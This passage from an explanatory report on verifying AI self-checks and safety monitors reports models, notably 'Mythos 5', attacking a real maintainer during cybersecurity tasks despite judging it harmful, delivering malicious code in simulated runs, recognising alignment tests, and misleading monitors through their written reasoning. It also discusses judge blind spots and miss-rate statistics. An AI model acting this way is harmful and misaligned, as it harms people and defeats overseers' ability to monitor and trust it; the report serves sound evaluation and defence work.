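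With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

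The model's verdict was too lenient in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, whereas in these replays it was often right but the model did not act on it. If a program had asked Mythos 5 whether each attack was harmful and stopped the ones it called harmful, many would have failed. A reset token offers less protection against this kind of failure, because the model has to produce it without being asked. Testers therefore have to verify a reset token by counting how often the model resets while writing, not by asking it which texts are harmful.

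Asking the model would have been less reliable in the original incident, where it had less evidence. Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was simulated, and did so more often as the task went on. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid reasons. All those they found in the models' answers supported the claim that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.

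Anthropic investigated four similar incidents and also found that Mythos 5 judged better without the earlier conversation. Its researchers showed single results from one incident to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely than the original to recognize them as signs of a real system.

These were cybersecurity tasks, some longer than ten hours, so the rates don't apply to an answer of a few paragraphs. But ordinary answers can have the same gap between judgement and behaviour, as GPT-5.4's did on dual-use prompts.

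### When the judge also supplied the training data

In most of these studies, another model assigns the score, and sometimes that model also helped build the training data. In the reset-token experiments, Llama Guard 2 helped select the training data and then graded the trained model's answers. Zhang and colleagues score Claude's self-assessments by how well they agree with a stronger model. In RLBF, a critic model defines violations during training, so the trained model learns any consistent mistakes the critic makes.

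Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers, of which 80 contain threats and 20 contain ruinous financial advice. The judge labels the threats harmful but the financial advice harmless. A self-check trained on this judge's labels could stop all 80 threats and none of the bad advice. If the same judge scores the test, the measured number of harmful answers falls from 80 to 0. The actual number falls from 100 to 20, so the model is much safer, but the test misses all the harmful answers that remain.

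Some safety studies use a keyword match instead, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". It doesn't share a model's blind spots, but it counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. It also counts an attack as successful when a model backtracks by removing one offensive sentence and then finishes a useful answer, because the result contains no refusal.

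Even an independent judge makes mistakes, and these matter more as the check improves. Let m be the share of delivered answers that are harmful, s the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The test then reports a harmful share of

m × s + (1 − m) × f

If the true failure rate m is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures (s) and wrongly flags 0.5% of other answers (f), the measured rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true one. About 85% of the reported failures are the judge's mistakes. A test of 3,000 answers would produce about 18 reported failures, few enough for people to read them all. They should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, because those include the harmful answers it missed.

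### A verification procedure

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and its developers have trained it to stop when its own answer becomes dangerous. A typical faulty answer would spend two paragraphs correctly explaining the dose of one medicine, then recommend a second that reacts badly with it.

Testers should start with the model's own mistakes. They can switch off the check, let the model answer a large number of questions, have pharmacists identify the dangerous drafts, and then run the check on those drafts. If 1% of the answers are dangerous, the model has to write 300,000 to produce 3,000 dangerous drafts. A screening model could reduce how much the pharmacists have to read, but they would still need to read some of the answers it had cleared.

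Natural mistakes may all occur at similar points, so the testers also need to control where in the answer a mistake appears. They can insert a dangerous sentence after 50, 500 or 2,000 tokens of a good answer and record how much of it the customer would see before the model halts. They should report these results separately from those for natural mistakes, since the model may be less likely to flag its own mistakes. If the check catches 99% of the inserted sentences but 85% of the model's own mistakes, the 85% better predicts what customers will receive.

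The developers also need to know how the check handles dangers they did not think of. They can train one version without examples of dangerous combinations and test it on those, then train another without examples of wrong doses, and so on. Anthropic tested self-assessment this way with cyberattacks and fraud.

A separate team that knows how the check works should then try to obtain dangerous advice without triggering it. The team should also try ordinary adversarial prompts, because in the reset-token experiments some of these worked better than prompts designed to prevent a reset. Publishing the hours spent, the team's access to the model and the number of successful attacks would help others interpret the result.

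The final judges should be pharmacists who did not help write the training data. They should see the answer without the model's reasoning, which can mislead a judge. Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. However, its live blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

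To measure false positives, the pharmacy can run the check on real conversations without letting it interrupt them. The sample has to be large. If the true rate is 0.05%, 10,000 harmless conversations would produce about five false alarms, but five alarms would also be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.12%. A million conversations would produce about 500 alarms and reduce the uncertainty to less than a tenth of the rate. Pharmacists could read those 500 conversations in a few days.

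Real conversations are much less useful for measuring misses. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful and the check catches 78% of those, it misses 22 harmful conversations in every million. A pharmacist would have to read about 45,000 unflagged conversations to find one, so the testers have to collect or create harmful drafts.

The model may also recognize the test. In 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

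A self-check could have the same problem if the model examines its text more carefully when it recognizes signs of a test. The pharmacy's testers can reduce this risk by using real customers' questions and keeping the model's normal instructions. They can also compare the self-check's results when the model mentions a test with those when it doesn't, although a model may recognize signs of a test without mentioning them.

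### What 3,000 trials without a miss can prove

Suppose the pharmacy runs the check on 3,000 dangerous drafts and it catches them all. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result over n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a miss rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A check with a higher miss rate would have an even smaller chance of a perfect result. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a miss is

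1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Lowering the limit by another factor of ten requires ten times as many trials. A single miss in the 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 0.1%.

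Trials are often not independent. If the testers write 30 dangerous answers and make 100 small variations of each, the check may treat all 100 variations of an answer the same way. In the worst case, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%. Checking one answer at 30 points doesn't give 30 independent trials either.

The limit also describes the average miss rate over all the drafts. If the 3,000 trials are spread evenly over five kinds of danger and four depths, each pair of danger and depth gets only 150. The testers can then exclude a miss rate above 2% for any one pair, such as dangerous medicine combinations after 2,000 tokens. Excluding a miss rate above 0.1% for each pair would take 60,000 trials.

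Above all, the calculation covers only cases like those in the test. Suppose 5% of the dangerous answers that customers receive are of a kind nobody tested, such as faulty advice on crushing slow-release tablets. The check might miss all of these, so the upper limit on the overall miss rate would be about 5.1%. Even a million more trials of the tested kinds would barely lower that limit.

The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. Three thousand failed attempts by one person are not independent trials, because each attempt builds on the last. The next idea may work every time it's used. It is better to report a red-teaming result as the amount of effort people spent without success than as a miss rate.

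Anthropic's search for incidents is an example of incomplete coverage. Its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed some in which a model had also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

### Confessions and internal states

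Developers could also train a model to be honest about its own work, an approach Joglekar and colleagues proposed in December 2025 under the name "confessions". Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as building on this and other work in which a model monitors itself. A confession may help with verification by revealing a fault that an outside judge would overlook.

Khullar and colleagues found the bias when monitoring presented the work as the model's own, and they name confessions as an example of such monitoring. They did not test a model trained to confess, so honesty training may reduce or remove the bias. To find out, researchers would have to compare confessions with verdicts on the same work in a new conversation, using tasks such as code where the truth doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

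A clean report is stronger evidence that an answer is sound if the model flags more of its real faults. Suppose 1% of answers are faulty, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If it flags 80% of the faulty ones, an answer with a clean report has a 0.2% chance of being faulty. If self-attribution bias halves that rate to 40%, the chance is 0.6%. A flag is useful in either case, because it is right 45% of the time at the higher rate and 29% at the lower one, often enough to justify a closer look.

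A model's answers may also depend on who it thinks will read them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A confession that goes straight to the developer is therefore not a neutral measurement, and testers should vary what they tell the model about its readers.

Reading the model's internal states avoids relying on what the model writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the state.

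Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. That could help the pharmacy's testers, who can't otherwise detect unspoken suspicion. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A fluent description could leave out the important part or contain errors that hardly affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

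A linear probe is simpler, but its high accuracy may come from detecting the style of the test answers. Even a detailed investigation may not give a clear result. When Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 incident, it found only weak evidence in the model's internal states that the model's statements were inconsistent with those states or overstated its confidence.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He says the need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

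For now, internal states are most useful for choosing which cases people should examine. If the pharmacy's model labels an answer safe but a probe gives it a high danger score, a pharmacist can read the answer and decide which is right. The testers would also need pharmacists to read some answers that both methods rated safe, because both could make the same mistake.
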